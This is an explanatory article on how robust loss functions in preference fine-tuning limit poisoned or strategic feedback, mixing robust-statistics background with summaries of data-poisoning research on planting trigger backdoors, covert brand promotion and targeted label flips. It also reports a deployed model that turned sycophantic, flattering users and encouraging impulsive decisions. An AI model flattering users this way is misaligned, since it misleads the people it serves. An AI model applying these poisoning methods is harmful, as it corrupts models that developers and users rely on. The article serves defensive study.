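# How robust loss functions limit the influence of strategic or adversarial feedback on fine-tuned models

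## How human comparisons train a model, and what makes an estimate robust

A robust loss function is a training objective that limits how much any single piece of data can change a model. For language models, much of that data consists of human judgements. A model that has only learned to continue text will produce a rude, padded or false answer about as readily as a good one, so developers show people two answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and adjust the model to produce more answers like the ones people pick. This adjustment of an already trained model is called fine-tuning. It depends on people judging carefully and sincerely, but some do neither. A paid worker may click at random to finish sooner, someone devoted to a cause may mark down every answer that criticises it, and a saboteur may favour answers he knows are harmful.

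Robust losses are one way to limit the influence of such a minority. They combine recent methods for training on comparisons with robust statistics, which developed separately. Robust statistics is a branch of mathematics that dates from the early 1960s and studies estimates that stay reliable when some of the data is bad.

### From a comparison to a changed model

A provider is a person or account that supplies feedback, and a comparison is one record of a prompt, two answers and a statement of which is better. For example, a prompt might ask what a mortgage is. Answer A explains it in three plain sentences, while answer B takes three paragraphs and gets the interest wrong. A provider reads both and marks A as better. The record includes the prompt, the two answers and the mark, but not the provider's reason or how much better A was.

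Developers pay annotators to make such marks, collect ratings from the users of their products, and reuse collections that others have published. Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, describe crowdsourcing as the typical source of feedback and mention ChatGPT as one of the platforms that supply it. Public collections include Stanford Human Preferences, UltraFeedback and Anthropic's HH-RLHF. A developer who downloads one of these has usually never dealt with the people who provided the feedback. The quality also varies, and Fujisawa and colleagues cite reports that more than 25% of the feedback in HH-RLHF is inconsistent. Two careful people can prefer different answers, so that figure does not measure the rate of cheating.

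To learn anything from these marks, a developer needs an assumption that links them to the quality of the answers. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that every answer y to a prompt x has a hidden score r(x, y), its reward, and that the chance of a person preferring A to B depends only on the gap between the two rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = exp r(x, A) / [exp r(x, A) + exp r(x, B)] = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

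Here σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A gap of 0 gives A a 50% chance of being chosen, a gap of 1 gives it 73%, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Under this model, even honest providers sometimes pick the worse answer, about 27% of the time at a gap of 1.

The older way to use the model, reinforcement learning from human feedback, has two stages. In the first stage, the developer trains a separate network, the reward model, to score answers. If a is the answer that the provider labelled better and b is the other, the reward model's margin on that comparison is z = r(x, a) − r(x, b), which is positive when the scores agree with the label and negative when they disagree. Training makes the recorded labels as probable as possible by minimising the average of −log σ(z) over all comparisons. In the second stage, the language model writes answers,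 the reward model scores them, and training raises the probability of answers that score well.

A reward model is accurate only on answers like those it was trained on. In the second stage, a language model trained only to maximize the reward model's scores can drift away from such answers or collapse into repeating a single high-scoring one. The developer therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference model, which is normally the language model as it was before this stage. The penalty is a positive number β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the two models' output probabilities differ. A large β keeps the model close to the reference model.

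Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the reward model. Their starting point is that the second stage has an exact solution on paper. Write π(y | x) for the probability that the language model gives answer y to prompt x, and π_ref(y | x) for the same probability under the reference model. For any reward r, the model that best trades reward against the penalty is

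π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Finding Z(x) means summing over every possible answer, which costs far too much. But one can turn the equation round and express the reward through the model:

r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Since Z(x) is the same for both answers, it cancels, and what remains is a margin that a developer can compute from the language model alone:

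z = β log [π(a | x) / π_ref(a | x)] − β log [π(b | x) / π_ref(b | x)]

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) adjusts the language model's own parameters to minimise the average of −log σ(z), using this z. In the mortgage example, the model starts out identical to the reference model, so z is 0 and the loss is log 2, about 0.693. Suppose training then doubles the probability of A and halves that of B. The two log ratios now differ by log 4, so with β at 0.1, z is 0.139 and the loss is 0.626. If the provider had marked B instead, the same change in the model would have given a z of −0.139 and a loss of 0.765, and training would have pushed the model the other way. The push is stronger when z is negative, meaning the model has shifted towards the rejected answer, and this determines much of the effect one false comparison can have.

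In both routes, the developer looks for the parameters that minimize a sum of −log σ(z) terms, one for each comparison. A false comparison adds one bad term to that sum. For some sixty years, statisticians have studied how bad terms affect such sums, mostly in a much simpler setting.

### Five numbers, one of them false

Five people time the same task and report 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 minutes. The mean and the median (the middle value) are both 6. If someone replaces the 6 with 1,000, the mean jumps to 204.8, far from every reported time, while the median rises to 7. If the 1,000 is then replaced with a million, the mean passes 200,000 and the median stays at 7.

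The mean and the median differ because they minimise different sums. Each is the number μ that minimises the total of ρ(u) over the data, where u is the signed distance from μ to a data point and ρ is a loss function. The mean uses the squared loss, ρ(u) = u², and the median uses the absolute value, ρ(u) = |u|. Statisticians call every estimate of this form an M-estimator.

Each data point can be thought of as pulling the estimate towards itself with a force equal to the slope of ρ, written ψ(u). The estimate settles where the pulls balance. Under squared loss, the pull grows in proportion to distance, so a single point a thousand units away can outweigh all the others. Under absolute loss, every point pulls equally hard at any distance, so only the number of points on each side matters.

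The Swiss statistician Peter Huber proposed a compromise in 1964. His loss is u²/2 when |u| is at most a chosen constant c, and c(|u| − c/2) when it is larger. The pull therefore grows in proportion to |u| up to c and is constant beyond it. With c = 1.345 and the natural spread of the reports taken as one minute, Huber's estimate on the spoiled data is 6.83. The 4 and the 5 each pull down with 1.345, the 1,000 pulls up with 1.345, and the 7 and the 8 pull up with 0.17 and 1.17. As with the median, replacing the 1,000 with a million would not change the estimate.

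John Tukey, the statistician whose work on contaminated data had started the field, later proposed a loss that goes further by ignoring data points that are far enough away. The pull of a data point at distance u is u(1 − u²/c²)² up to distance c and zero beyond that. With c = 4.685, the 1,000 has no effect on the estimate, which returns to exactly 6, the value given by the four honest reports.

Dividing the pull by the distance gives a weight, which shows how much each loss trusts a data point compared with squared loss.

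| Distance from the estimate | Squared loss | Huber, c = 1.345 | Tukey, c = 4.685 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.34 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.13 | 0 |

The two constants reflect a trade-off between protection and precision. Klooster and Nielsen (2025), in *On (in)consistency of M-estimators under contamination*, explain that these values give 95% efficiency on clean, normally distributed data, which means that the robust estimate from 100 clean observations is about as precise as the plain mean of 95. This loss of precision is an example of a clean cost, the quality that a defence loses when nobody has corrupted the data. A smaller c would give more protection but lose more precision on clean data.

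### Measuring robustness

To compare estimates in general, statisticians need a description of bad data, and the standard one also goes back to Huber's work of 1964. His contamination model supposes that the observations come from a mixture

(1 − ε)F + εH

in which F is the distribution of good data, H is a distribution about which the analyst knows nothing, and ε is the corrupted share. Fujisawa and colleagues carry the model over to comparisons by letting H produce label flips, which are comparisons whose better and worse answers have changed places.

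One measure of robustness asks what a very small ε does. Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, treated an estimate as a function T of the whole distribution and studied its first derivative. Put all the contamination on one value d and write δ_d for the distribution that always yields d. The influence function is

IF(d) = limit, as ε shrinks to 0, of [T((1 − ε)F + εδ_d) − T(F)] / ε

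The influence function gives the shift in the estimate per unit of contamination at d. For the mean, it equals d minus the mean of the good data, which grows without limit as d does. For M-estimators in general, it is proportional to the pull ψ, so it depends on the shape of the loss. If the pull is bounded, the estimate has bounded influence, meaning no single data point can move it by more than a fixed amount. The median and Huber's estimate both have this property. If the pull also falls back to zero as the point becomes more extreme, the estimate is called redescending. Tukey's is the best-known example.

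Tukey also devised a version for actual data, the sensitivity curve. It is the change in an estimate when one observation is added to a sample, multiplied by the new sample size. For the four honest reports 4, 5, 7 and 8, all four estimates equal 6. Adding the 1,000 gives the curve a value of 994 for the mean, 5 for the median, 4.1 for Huber's estimate and 0 for Tukey's.

An influence function describes the effect of only a very small amount of contamination. For larger amounts, statisticians use the breakdown point, the smallest corrupted share of the data that can move an estimate arbitrarily far. The mean's breakdown point is effectively zero, because one false number can ruin it however large the sample. The median's is one half. Among the five reports, two false ones cannot move the median past 8, but three can move it anywhere. *A theoretical framework for M-posteriors* (2025) gives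 the general limit that an estimate of a centre cannot have a breakdown point above one half if it shifts by the same amount as its data. Huber's estimate reaches this limit. Redescending estimates usually fall short of it, by an amount that depends on how the uncorrupted data are distributed.

An estimate with a high breakdown point can stay finite under heavy contamination and still be wrong. Klooster and Nielsen prove that the median and Huber's estimate both miss the true centre when the contamination falls on one side, and that more data do not help. For normally distributed data, if a tenth of the observations are false and all lie above the good ones, the median converges to a value 0.14 standard deviations too high, and at three tenths the error is 0.57. Tukey's estimate does converge to the true centre, but only if the false values lie far outside the range of the good ones and the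 good share exceeds a bound somewhat above one half. How far outside they must lie depends on the spread of the good data, and the usual estimates of spread are inconsistent under contamination.

Practitioners have sometimes treated a breakdown point near one half as a goal in itself. Huber (2002), in *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Robust Statistics*, thought that insisting on it uncritically was as foolish as uncritically using a procedure that breaks down below 5%. Ke and Avella Medina (2026), in *The Threshold Breakdown Point*, object that the classical definition concerns only arbitrarily large errors, whereas in most applications a moderate error already matters. They instead measure the share of observations that someone must change to move an estimate by a set amount. For the median of the five reports, that share is one in five for a shift of 1 minute, two in five for 2 minutes,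 and three in five for anything larger. This measure is more useful for fine-tuning, because a feedback provider who wants to promote a taste needs a moderate shift in a chosen direction and gains nothing from a model that produces nonsense.

### A comparison carries one bit

The false report of 1,000 minutes was easy to neutralise because it was absurd. If the liar had reported 9 minutes instead, the mean would move only to 6.6. The median would still go to 7 and Huber's estimate to 6.83. Tukey's redescending estimate, which the 1,000 did not move, would go to 6.90. With this plausible lie, the mean is closest to the truth, and Tukey's estimate is nearly as far off as the median.

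Robust methods of this kind identify bad data by distance, so they need the bad data to lie apart from the rest. *Discussion of "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather* reports that the computer scientist Raymond Ng described this at a conference in 2002 with a line from Sesame Street: "one of these things is not like the others". If data points are bad in this sense, a redescending estimate of a centre does not break down even when 99% of them are bad.

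A label can only be A or B, so a false one can't stand out by its distance from the rest. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) shows this in a simplified setting, where a list of numerical features describes each answer and the margin depends on the difference between the two lists. Flipping the label reverses the sign of that difference but doesn't change its length. The prompt is still ordinary, and the model really did give both answers. An attacker who only flips labels therefore leaves nothing in the record that looks extreme, though one who can also write the prompts and answers can do more.

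Classical measures of robustness do not suit comparison data well. Training a reward model whose score is a weighted sum of features is a form of logistic regression, the standard method for predicting a yes or a no. *Breakdown and groups* points out that in logistic regression an estimator that ignores the data and always returns zero has a breakdown point of 1, the best possible score. However, *Robust Parametric Classification and Variable Selection by a Minimum Distance Criterion* (2011) describes how outliers in logistic regression shrink the coefficients towards zero, which it calls implosion breakdown, and reports that with p predictors 2p badly placed outliers are enough. A reward model with all its coefficients at zero would rate both answers in every pair as equally likely to be preferred, and a test that checks for estimates growing to infinity would miss this failure.

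Honest disagreement makes false labels even harder to detect. If the true reward gap between two answers is 1, 73% of honest providers prefer the better one. If someone then flips a random tenth of the labels, that share falls to 68%. Honest providers would produce the same share for a pair with a gap of 0.78, so no loss function can distinguish the two cases from these labels alone.

A robust loss for comparisons therefore needs another way to identify outliers, and the available one is the margin. A label is suspect when the model being trained scores the rejected response well above the chosen one. Fujisawa and colleagues build on this idea and state the assumption it requires, that a model fitted to the true preferences would give flipped comparisons a negligible probability. This is reasonable for lopsided pairs. A flipped label has a probability of less than 1% at a gap of 5, but 27%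 at a gap of 1, and a loss that discounted every label that improbable would discard many honest ones.

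## Defining the threat: what a dishonest minority can change

A false comparison can come from someone who misread an answer, someone who wants the model to do harm, or someone who likes short answers and marks down every long one to push the model further toward short answers. All three leave the same kind of record, but they mislabel different comparisons, and which comparisons are mislabeled largely determines how much damage a given number of false labels can do.

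Honest mistakes fall more or less anywhere in the data. In the earlier example, flipping a random tenth of the labels lowered the share that favoured the better answer from 73% to 68%. Suppose there are 10,000 such comparisons, 1,200 of them about medicines. The 1,000 random flips lower the share on medicines no more than elsewhere, and a model trained on the result still prefers the better answers. A saboteur who puts all 1,000 flips into the medical comparisons lowers the share there to 35%, so the model learns to prefer the worse answers. If he flips only correct labels, he needs just 277 flips, less than 3% of the data, to make most of the medical labels favour the worse answer. The local corrupted share, which is the corrupted share of the comparisons that bear on one kind of prompt or behaviour, therefore matters far more in this example than the overall corrupted share.

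Yang and colleagues draw the same line between random errors and flips that an attacker has chosen, and they observe that earlier work on robust versions of DPO mostly dealt with random errors or with shifts in the data. (A separate 2026 paper by Yang develops a targeted label-flip attack.)

The person who marks down long answers is giving strategic feedback. Unlike a careless rater or a saboteur, he misreports his real preferences so that the model will follow them more closely. He would presumably report honestly if exaggeration gained him nothing, so a developer can try to change his incentives. This is unlikely to work on a saboteur, so the developer has to limit the saboteur's influence instead.

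### What an attacker can change, know and want

A result about poisoning, the deliberate corruption of training data, means little unless we know what the attacker was allowed to do. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023), the attacker is an annotator who writes prompts and labels the answers, but the model writes the answers. In *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024), the attacker adds complete comparisons, including his own answers, to a public dataset that developers later download. An attacker might also control whole accounts, and fake accounts can defeat a limit on what each person contributes.

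Researchers usually state the size of an attack as a percentage of the data, which can hide how much work it takes. Baumgärtner and colleagues poisoned Stanford Human Preferences with 3,500 comparisons, 1% of its 349,000. Poisoning 5% of the harmlessness data in HH-RLHF would take fewer, about 2,100.

The attacker's knowledge also matters. An attacker who knows nothing about the model can only corrupt comparisons at random or by topic. *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) compares this attacker with one who has a copy of the model trained on the clean data and uses it to choose which comparisons to corrupt.

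Finally, attackers have different goals. One may want to make the model worse for everybody. Another may want a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular word or phrase, called the trigger. A company might want the model to praise its product. The most demanding goal is to make the model's answers match those of a specific model the attacker has chosen. *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) tested two of these goals, promoting a name and reducing a quality such as helpfulness, both only when a trigger is present.

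| Experiment | Models | Training | Corrupted share | Attacker's goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr | LLaMA-2, 7 and 13 billion parameters | Reward model, then reinforcement learning | 0.5–10% | Harmful answers after a trigger |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues | FLAN-T5, 3 billion (reward model) and 11 billion | Reward model, then repeated selection of the best answers | 1% and 4.6% | Praise or criticism of a named company or group |
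| Pathmanathan and colleagues | Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma, about 7 billion | DPO | 0.1–5% with a trigger, up to 50% without | Harmful answers |
| Fu and colleagues | 22 models, 0.5 to 32 billion | Mainly DPO | 3% and 5% | Mentions of a name, or worse answers, after a trigger |

These models date from 2022 to 2024 and are much weaker than the leading models of 2026. The experiments show which kinds of attack can work, but their percentages are not thresholds for current systems.

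### Hidden triggers

Rando and Tramèr added a secret word to some of the prompts in HH-RLHF's harmlessness data and swapped the labels on those prompts, so that the more harmful answer counted as better. With no poisoning, their smaller reward model scored the safe answer above the harmful one in 73% of test pairs, whether or not the prompt contained the secret word. When the word was present, this fell to 42.5% with 0.5% of the comparisons poisoned (212 records), and to 28% with 5% poisoned. Accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed at about 74% throughout, so the usual accuracy check would not have revealed the poisoning.

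Corrupting the language model itself was much harder. Rando and Tramèr trained it against the poisoned reward model with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The backdoor appeared only when at least 5% of the comparisons were poisoned, or 3% if PPO ran over the prompts twice or the attacker poisoned only prompts about murder. When only murder prompts were poisoned, the effect hardly spread to other harmful topics. They suspected that 5% would be impractical for a real attacker. But they also assumed that nobody checked the labels and that the developer used the same prompts in both stages of training, both of which help the attacker.

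The backdoor is easy to plant in the reward model because no honest comparison contains the secret word, so every comparison that does contain it is corrupted. The honest majority's comparisons provide evidence about harmful answers in general, but not about harmful answers that follow the secret word.

Pathmanathan and colleagues used the same data with DPO. Random poisoning needed 4–5% of the comparisons, much as with PPO, but an attacker who chose well which comparisons to poison achieved a similar effect with 0.5%. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the answers from 1 to 5. After five passes over the data, Llama 2 scored 3.42 when the attacker chose which 0.5% of the comparisons to poison, compared with 2.26 when 0.5% were poisoned at random and 3.43 when 4% were poisoned at random.

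The comparisons chosen for flipping were those with the largest margins under a model trained on clean data, meaning that model most strongly favoured the better answer. Once flipped, they have the most negative margins, so DPO gives them the most weight. A loss that discounts large negative margins should in principle discount these comparisons first. However, that only works if the model learns the honest preference before the false one, and for prompts containing a trigger there are no honest comparisons to learn from.

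This attack would be difficult for an outsider, because it requires a model trained on the clean data and the most useful comparisons differ between models. Mistral and Gemma shared 22% of their top 0.5% of comparisons, and Llama 2's had almost no overlap with either. The 0.5% figure therefore applies to a very well informed attacker. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on hidden backdoors, summarises this work and notes that simple anomaly detection failed to stop the attacks.

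Without a trigger, the attack required far more poisoned data. On Mistral, poisoning a chosen 25% of the comparisons did about as much harm as flipping a random 50%, which leaves the labels with no information. Here the false comparisons compete directly with honest ones about the same behaviour.

### How the damage grows with the corrupted share

Fu and colleagues ran the widest of these tests. In one set of attacks, they added a trigger phrase to 3% of the HH-RLHF comparisons and edited the preferred answers in those comparisons to mention "Tesla", "Starbucks", "Trump" or "Immigration". They measured how much more often each trained model used the inserted word when the trigger was present. The average increase was 0.7 percentage points for Yi-1.5-9b and 82 points for Qwen-1.5-14b. Size alone did not protect a model, since larger models were less vulnerable in the Yi-1.5 family but more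 vulnerable in the Qwen-2.5 family. The choice of trigger mattered just as much. With Llama-3-8b and "Tesla", the increase ranged from 5 to 97 points across eight triggers.

In the other set, they poisoned 5% of UltraFeedback to worsen one quality of the answers. Helpfulness fell by 21 to 58 points, depending on the model, but honesty never fell by more than 12. Some behaviours are evidently easier to corrupt than others, even with the same budget and method.

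They also varied the corrupted share from 0.01% to 5% and found that the logarithm of the name's frequency rose roughly in a straight line. For Llama-3-8b and "Tesla" the fitted line is

log f = 143.37 r − 7.41

where f is the frequency and r the corrupted share. If the logarithm is natural, each additional percentage point of poison multiplies the frequency by about 4.2. The line gives a frequency of 0.06% with no poison, 0.25% at a share of 1%, 4.5% at 3% and 79% at 5%.

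In the curve that Fu and colleagues fitted for this model and name, very small amounts of poison did little, and most of the damage came between 3% and 5%. This seems more encouraging than their conclusion that even a small amount of poison can change a model dramatically. On that curve, a defence that cancelled half of a 5% attack would cut the frequency from 79% to about 2%. Partial protection could therefore help a great deal, though for other models and names the curve was steeper or fitted less well.

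Removing a known trigger phrase from the data would not always be enough. In a further test, the poisoned prompts gave the year as 2024 or 2025, and the clean ones gave it as 2022 or 2023. Llama-3-8b's helpfulness score was about 63 for the clean years and 27 for the poisoned ones. For 2026 and 2027, which never appeared in training, it was 28 and 32, so the model had learned something closer to "2024 or later" than to a fixed phrase.

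They repeated an attack on Llama-2-7b with five training objectives, including rDPO, a robust version of DPO designed for labels flipped at random. The targeted quality fell by an average of 30.0 points under DPO and 28.6 under rDPO, so protection against random errors barely helped against this attack. It fell by less under another objective, IPO (22.7 points), but the poison also changed the model's behaviour more when the trigger was absent. These averages cover only two qualities and one model.

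### Promotion without a trigger

The attack in *Best-of-Venom* uses no trigger, yet it worked with false comparisons amounting to 1% of the Stanford data and 4.6% of the helpfulness data in HH-RLHF. Baumgärtner and colleagues chose six names, among them Coca Cola, Pfizer and refugees, and tried to make the model mention each one favourably or unfavourably, which made 24 attacks across the two data sets. Each false comparison ranked an answer that mentioned the name in the desired tone above an ordinary answer or one with the opposite tone.

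On the HH-RLHF data, the poisoned reward models scored the promotional answer higher than the original preferred answer in 88% of test pairs, against 22% for a clean reward model. Their accuracy on ordinary comparisons did not change. The language model then generated 32 answers to each prompt and was trained on the one the reward model scored highest. After three rounds, 18 of the 24 attacks had succeeded, meaning that the desired mention became more frequent and appeared for at least 10% of prompts. All six favourable attacks on HH-RLHF produced the desired mention in at least 95% of answers. Unfavourable mentions were harder to produce.

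A small budget was probably enough here for the same reason as with a trigger. Coca Cola is an ordinary name, but few honest comparisons mention it, so corrupted comparisons make up a large share of those that do. An attacker who wants to advertise a drink therefore has far fewer honest judgements to outweigh than one who wants to make a model generally less helpful, who has to outweigh thousands.

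In practice, people would easily notice the strongest results, because the model brings up a soft drink in nearly every answer. Besides using false comparisons, the attackers benefited from having their promotional answers among the examples on which the language model trained before the selection began, so it already mentioned the name now and then. Baumgärtner and colleagues estimate that an attacker who could corrupt only the reward model would succeed mainly with names that the clean model uses in more than about 5% of its answers. They suggest taking the reward model's data and the language model's examples from different sources, so that one attacker is less likely to reach both.

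### How many comparisons an attacker needs

Experiments test particular attacks, and a better one may exist. Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) analyze the problem mathematically in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*. Their attacker adds m comparisons to n honest ones to bring the trained model within a set distance of a chosen target. They assume the attacker knows the honest data, the reference model and the training method, and can find a pair of answers with any desired difference in features. They also assume that rewards are weighted sums of features and that the language model's log probabilities have a similar form.

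For training with a reward model, let ω be the list of weights that would lead to the target. The weights settle where all the pulls on them balance, as in the earlier example of the five reported times. At ω, an added comparison with margin z pulls in the attacker's direction with strength

z · σ(−z) = z / (1 + e^z)

This is 0 when z is 0, because the comparison then has no component in the direction of ω. It peaks at 0.278 when z is about 1.28 and falls again as z grows, since the loss hardly pushes on a comparison the model already agrees with. The attacker therefore cannot get more than 0.278 out of any one comparison, and he must add enough of them to balance the honest data and a penalty on large weights. When each comparison concerns a single prompt, the number needed is at most

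m ≤ (λ‖ω‖² + 2n‖ω‖) / 0.278, rounded up

where λ is the strength of the penalty and ‖ω‖ is the length of the list ω.

This bound grows in proportion to n, which supports stating attack budgets as shares of the dataset. But it is very loose. With ‖ω‖ = 1 and a negligible λ, it guarantees success only once the attacker adds about seven comparisons for every honest one, whereas attacks in the experiments succeeded with a few in a hundred.

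For DPO, Nika and colleagues also prove a minimum. If d is the distance between the parameters of the target and those of the reference model, and s is an allowance for the permitted error, then

m ≥ (λ / 0.278)(d − s)² − n

approximately, when d is larger than s. The minimum rises with the square of the distance, and they conclude that DPO becomes less susceptible than training with a reward model as the target moves further from the reference model.

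The −n at the end weakens the bound. With the 42,537 comparisons in the harmlessness data, a λ of 1 and no allowance for error, the minimum stays at or below zero until d exceeds about 109, a huge distance when every feature list has a length of at most 1. Nika and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is uninformative when the honest data set is large relative to the distance. They argue that real targets tend to lie far from the reference model, but those targets may still be too close for the bound to be useful with a data set of this size.

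The experiments seem to point the other way, since attacks on DPO succeeded with 0.5% of the data poisoned, while attacks on PPO needed about 5%. Part of the difference comes from how the attacker chose which comparisons to poison. With random selection, attacks on both methods needed about 4–5%, and selecting the pairs with the largest reward gaps had not made poisoning more efficient against PPO. The theory also assumes that the second stage of training finds the exact optimum for the poisoned reward model, but in Rando and Tramèr's experiments, most of the resistance to poisoning arose in that stage. Nika and colleagues leave attacks that only flip existing labels to future work, so neither the theory nor the experiments settle which method is safer in general.

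### Ratings from ordinary users

In all these attacks, someone tampers with a data set or works as an annotator. Rando and Tramèr warned that the problem could get worse if developers automatically trained on feedback from millions of untrusted chat users. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, report that a single user with no special access can change a model's behaviour for everyone, using only prompts and upvotes or downvotes. The attack works because a model's answers to the same prompt vary, so the attacker can vote to reinforce the ones they want. With votes that all followed the service's rules, Hillel and colleagues inserted invented facts and false financial news, and made a model more likely to write insecure code.

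Users can give harmful feedback without intending to attack training. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) describes a real user in existing chat logs who responded positively when the model gave answers that its safety training should have prevented. He may simply have been pleased to get what he asked for. A developer who treated his approval as a sign of quality would still teach the model to give such answers.

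The best-known case from a deployed product involved no known attacker. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025), OpenAI said that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour more agreeable answers. The company believed that this change, combined with others, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Tests before release had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it, although some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off.

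The ratings probably contributed to the model's flattery, but OpenAI did not isolate their effect. If they did contribute, a robust loss would probably not have helped, because it protects the majority's preference from a dissenting minority, and the users who liked being agreed with may well have been the majority.

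## Measuring how far one false comparison moves the model

The poisoning experiments measured the combined effect of hundreds or thousands of false comparisons. A loss function treats each comparison separately, so we need to know the effect of a single false one to see how the loss can limit it. That effect depends on how strongly the false comparison pulls on the model's parameters and how strongly the rest of the data constrains them.

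### The push from one comparison

The calculation is simplest in a log-linear model, where the log probability of an answer is a weighted sum of its fixed features ψ(x, y), up to a constant that depends only on the prompt. Training adjusts only the weights, θ. When a provider labels answer a better than answer b, the comparison enters the calculation through the feature difference

v = ψ(x, a) − ψ(x, b)

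If accuracy and length were the only features of the two mortgage answers, v would record how much more accurate and how much shorter A is than B. The gradient of the DPO loss for this comparison is

−σ(−z) · β · v

Training moves against the gradient, so it shifts the weights along v, towards answers that resemble the one labelled better. The gradient weight, σ(−z), scales this shift according to the margin. It is 0.05 at a margin of 3, where the model already ranks the two answers as the label does, 0.5 at a margin of 0, and 0.95 at −3, where the model ranks them the other way. It never exceeds 1, however negative the margin.

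Swapping the label reverses the sign of both v and z, so the gradient becomes +σ(z)βv. Since σ(z) and σ(−z) always add up to 1, the flip changes the gradient by

σ(z)βv + σ(−z)βv = βv

The result does not depend on the current weights θ. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) proves this identity for log-linear DPO and a similar one for reward models whose score is a weighted sum of features. A flip removes an honest push and adds a false one, and the sizes of the two pushes always add up to the same total. At a margin of 3, the honest comparison contributes 0.05 and the false one contributes 0.95. At a margin of −3, the figures are reversed.

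The size of the change therefore depends only on β and v. Yang and colleagues assume that every feature vector has length at most 1, so v has length at most 2 and one flip changes the gradient by at most 2β. Without such a limit the change is unbounded, because an attacker who writes his own answers could give them extreme features. A flip has no effect when v is zero, as it was for 35,256 of the 160,000 training comparisons in the Stanford Human Preferences data that Yang and colleagues used to test their defences.

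### Squared loss

IPO (Identity Preference Optimization), which lost somewhat less quality than DPO in one of the poisoning tests, replaces the logistic loss with a squared one. In the notation used here, its loss is proportional to (z − ½)², so training pushes every margin towards one half. The push grows in proportion to the distance from that target, as it does for the mean of the five reported times. DPO's push levels off, more like that of Huber's estimate. The table shows both, scaled so that the push at a margin of 0 is 1.

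| Margin z | Push under DPO | Push under IPO |
|---|---|---|
| −50 | 2.00 | 101 |
| −5 | 1.99 | 11 |
| −1 | 1.46 | 3 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.76 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.24 | −3 |

Fujisawa and colleagues therefore class DPO's influence as bounded and IPO's as unbounded. DPO's influence is not redescending, because the push from a badly mismatched label approaches its maximum instead of falling to zero. They show that several robust variants of DPO share this weakness.

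IPO may be less fragile in practice than the classification suggests. The classification describes the limit in which a false comparison's margin goes to minus infinity, but IPO counteracts such margins by pulling every margin towards one half. In a log-linear model, flipping the label of an existing comparison changes IPO's gradient by a constant, 2v/β, just as it changes DPO's by βv. Influence is unlimited only when someone adds a false comparison, and it becomes very large only if the model gives that comparison an extremely negative margin.

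### From a push to a shift

A given push can move the parameters a long way or hardly at all. A flip upsets the balance of pushes at which training on clean data settles, and the parameters move until the other comparisons push back hard enough to restore it. How far they must move depends on the curvature of the loss, meaning how quickly its slope changes as the parameters move. The Hessian, H, is the matrix of second derivatives that records this curvature in every direction. For one flip among n comparisons, with H taken from the average loss,

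change in θ ≈ −H⁻¹ · βv / n

Fujisawa and colleagues derive an influence function that multiplies the inverse Hessian by the gradient of the loss on the false comparison at the parameters learned from clean data. A false comparison therefore moves the parameters further when the loss has lower curvature.

Under DPO, each comparison adds curvature only along its own feature difference v. If v has length 1, this curvature is β²σ(z)σ(−z), which reaches its maximum of β²/4 at a margin of 0.

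Suppose n comparisons all concern the same feature difference, of length 1, and the providers split evenly over which answer is better. The trained model then has a margin of 0. One flip changes the average gradient by β/n, and the curvature is β²/4, so the parameter moves by about

(β/n) / (β²/4) = 4/(βn)

With β at 1, this is 0.004 when n is 1,000 and 1 when n is 4.

The formula is a first-order estimate that treats the curvature as constant while the parameter moves, so it is unreliable when one comparison is a large share of the data. The estimate can be checked in this example because the trained model reproduces the share of providers on each side. With 1,000 comparisons, one flip changes the split from 500–500 to 499–501, and the margin moves by log(501/499), which is 0.004 as predicted. With four comparisons, one flip changes the split from 2–2 to 1–3, and the margin moves by log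 3, or 1.10, so the estimate is about a tenth too low. A second flip makes the four labels unanimous. The loss then has no minimum and the margin falls without bound, whereas the formula predicts a total shift of only 2.

For log-linear models, Yang and colleagues bound how much a parameter shift can change behaviour. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between the original and shifted models' answers to any prompt is at most half the squared distance between their parameters. A shift of 0.004 therefore gives a divergence of at most 0.000008, and a shift of 1.10 gives at most about 0.6.

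A smaller β lets each flip move the parameter further. It weakens the flip's push, but it reduces the curvature faster, in proportion to β². At a β of 0.1, the parameter in the large example moves by 0.04 instead of 0.004, and the odds of the model giving one answer rather than the other change by about 4% instead of 0.4%. The margin moves by 4/n in both cases because it includes a factor of β.

One flipped comparison moves the margin least when providers are evenly split. If 95% of providers agree, the margin is about 3 and the curvature is less than a fifth as large, so one flip among 1,000 moves the margin by 0.021. However, the model's predicted share of providers who prefer the better answer still falls by only 0.1 percentage points.

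### Coverage matters more than dataset size

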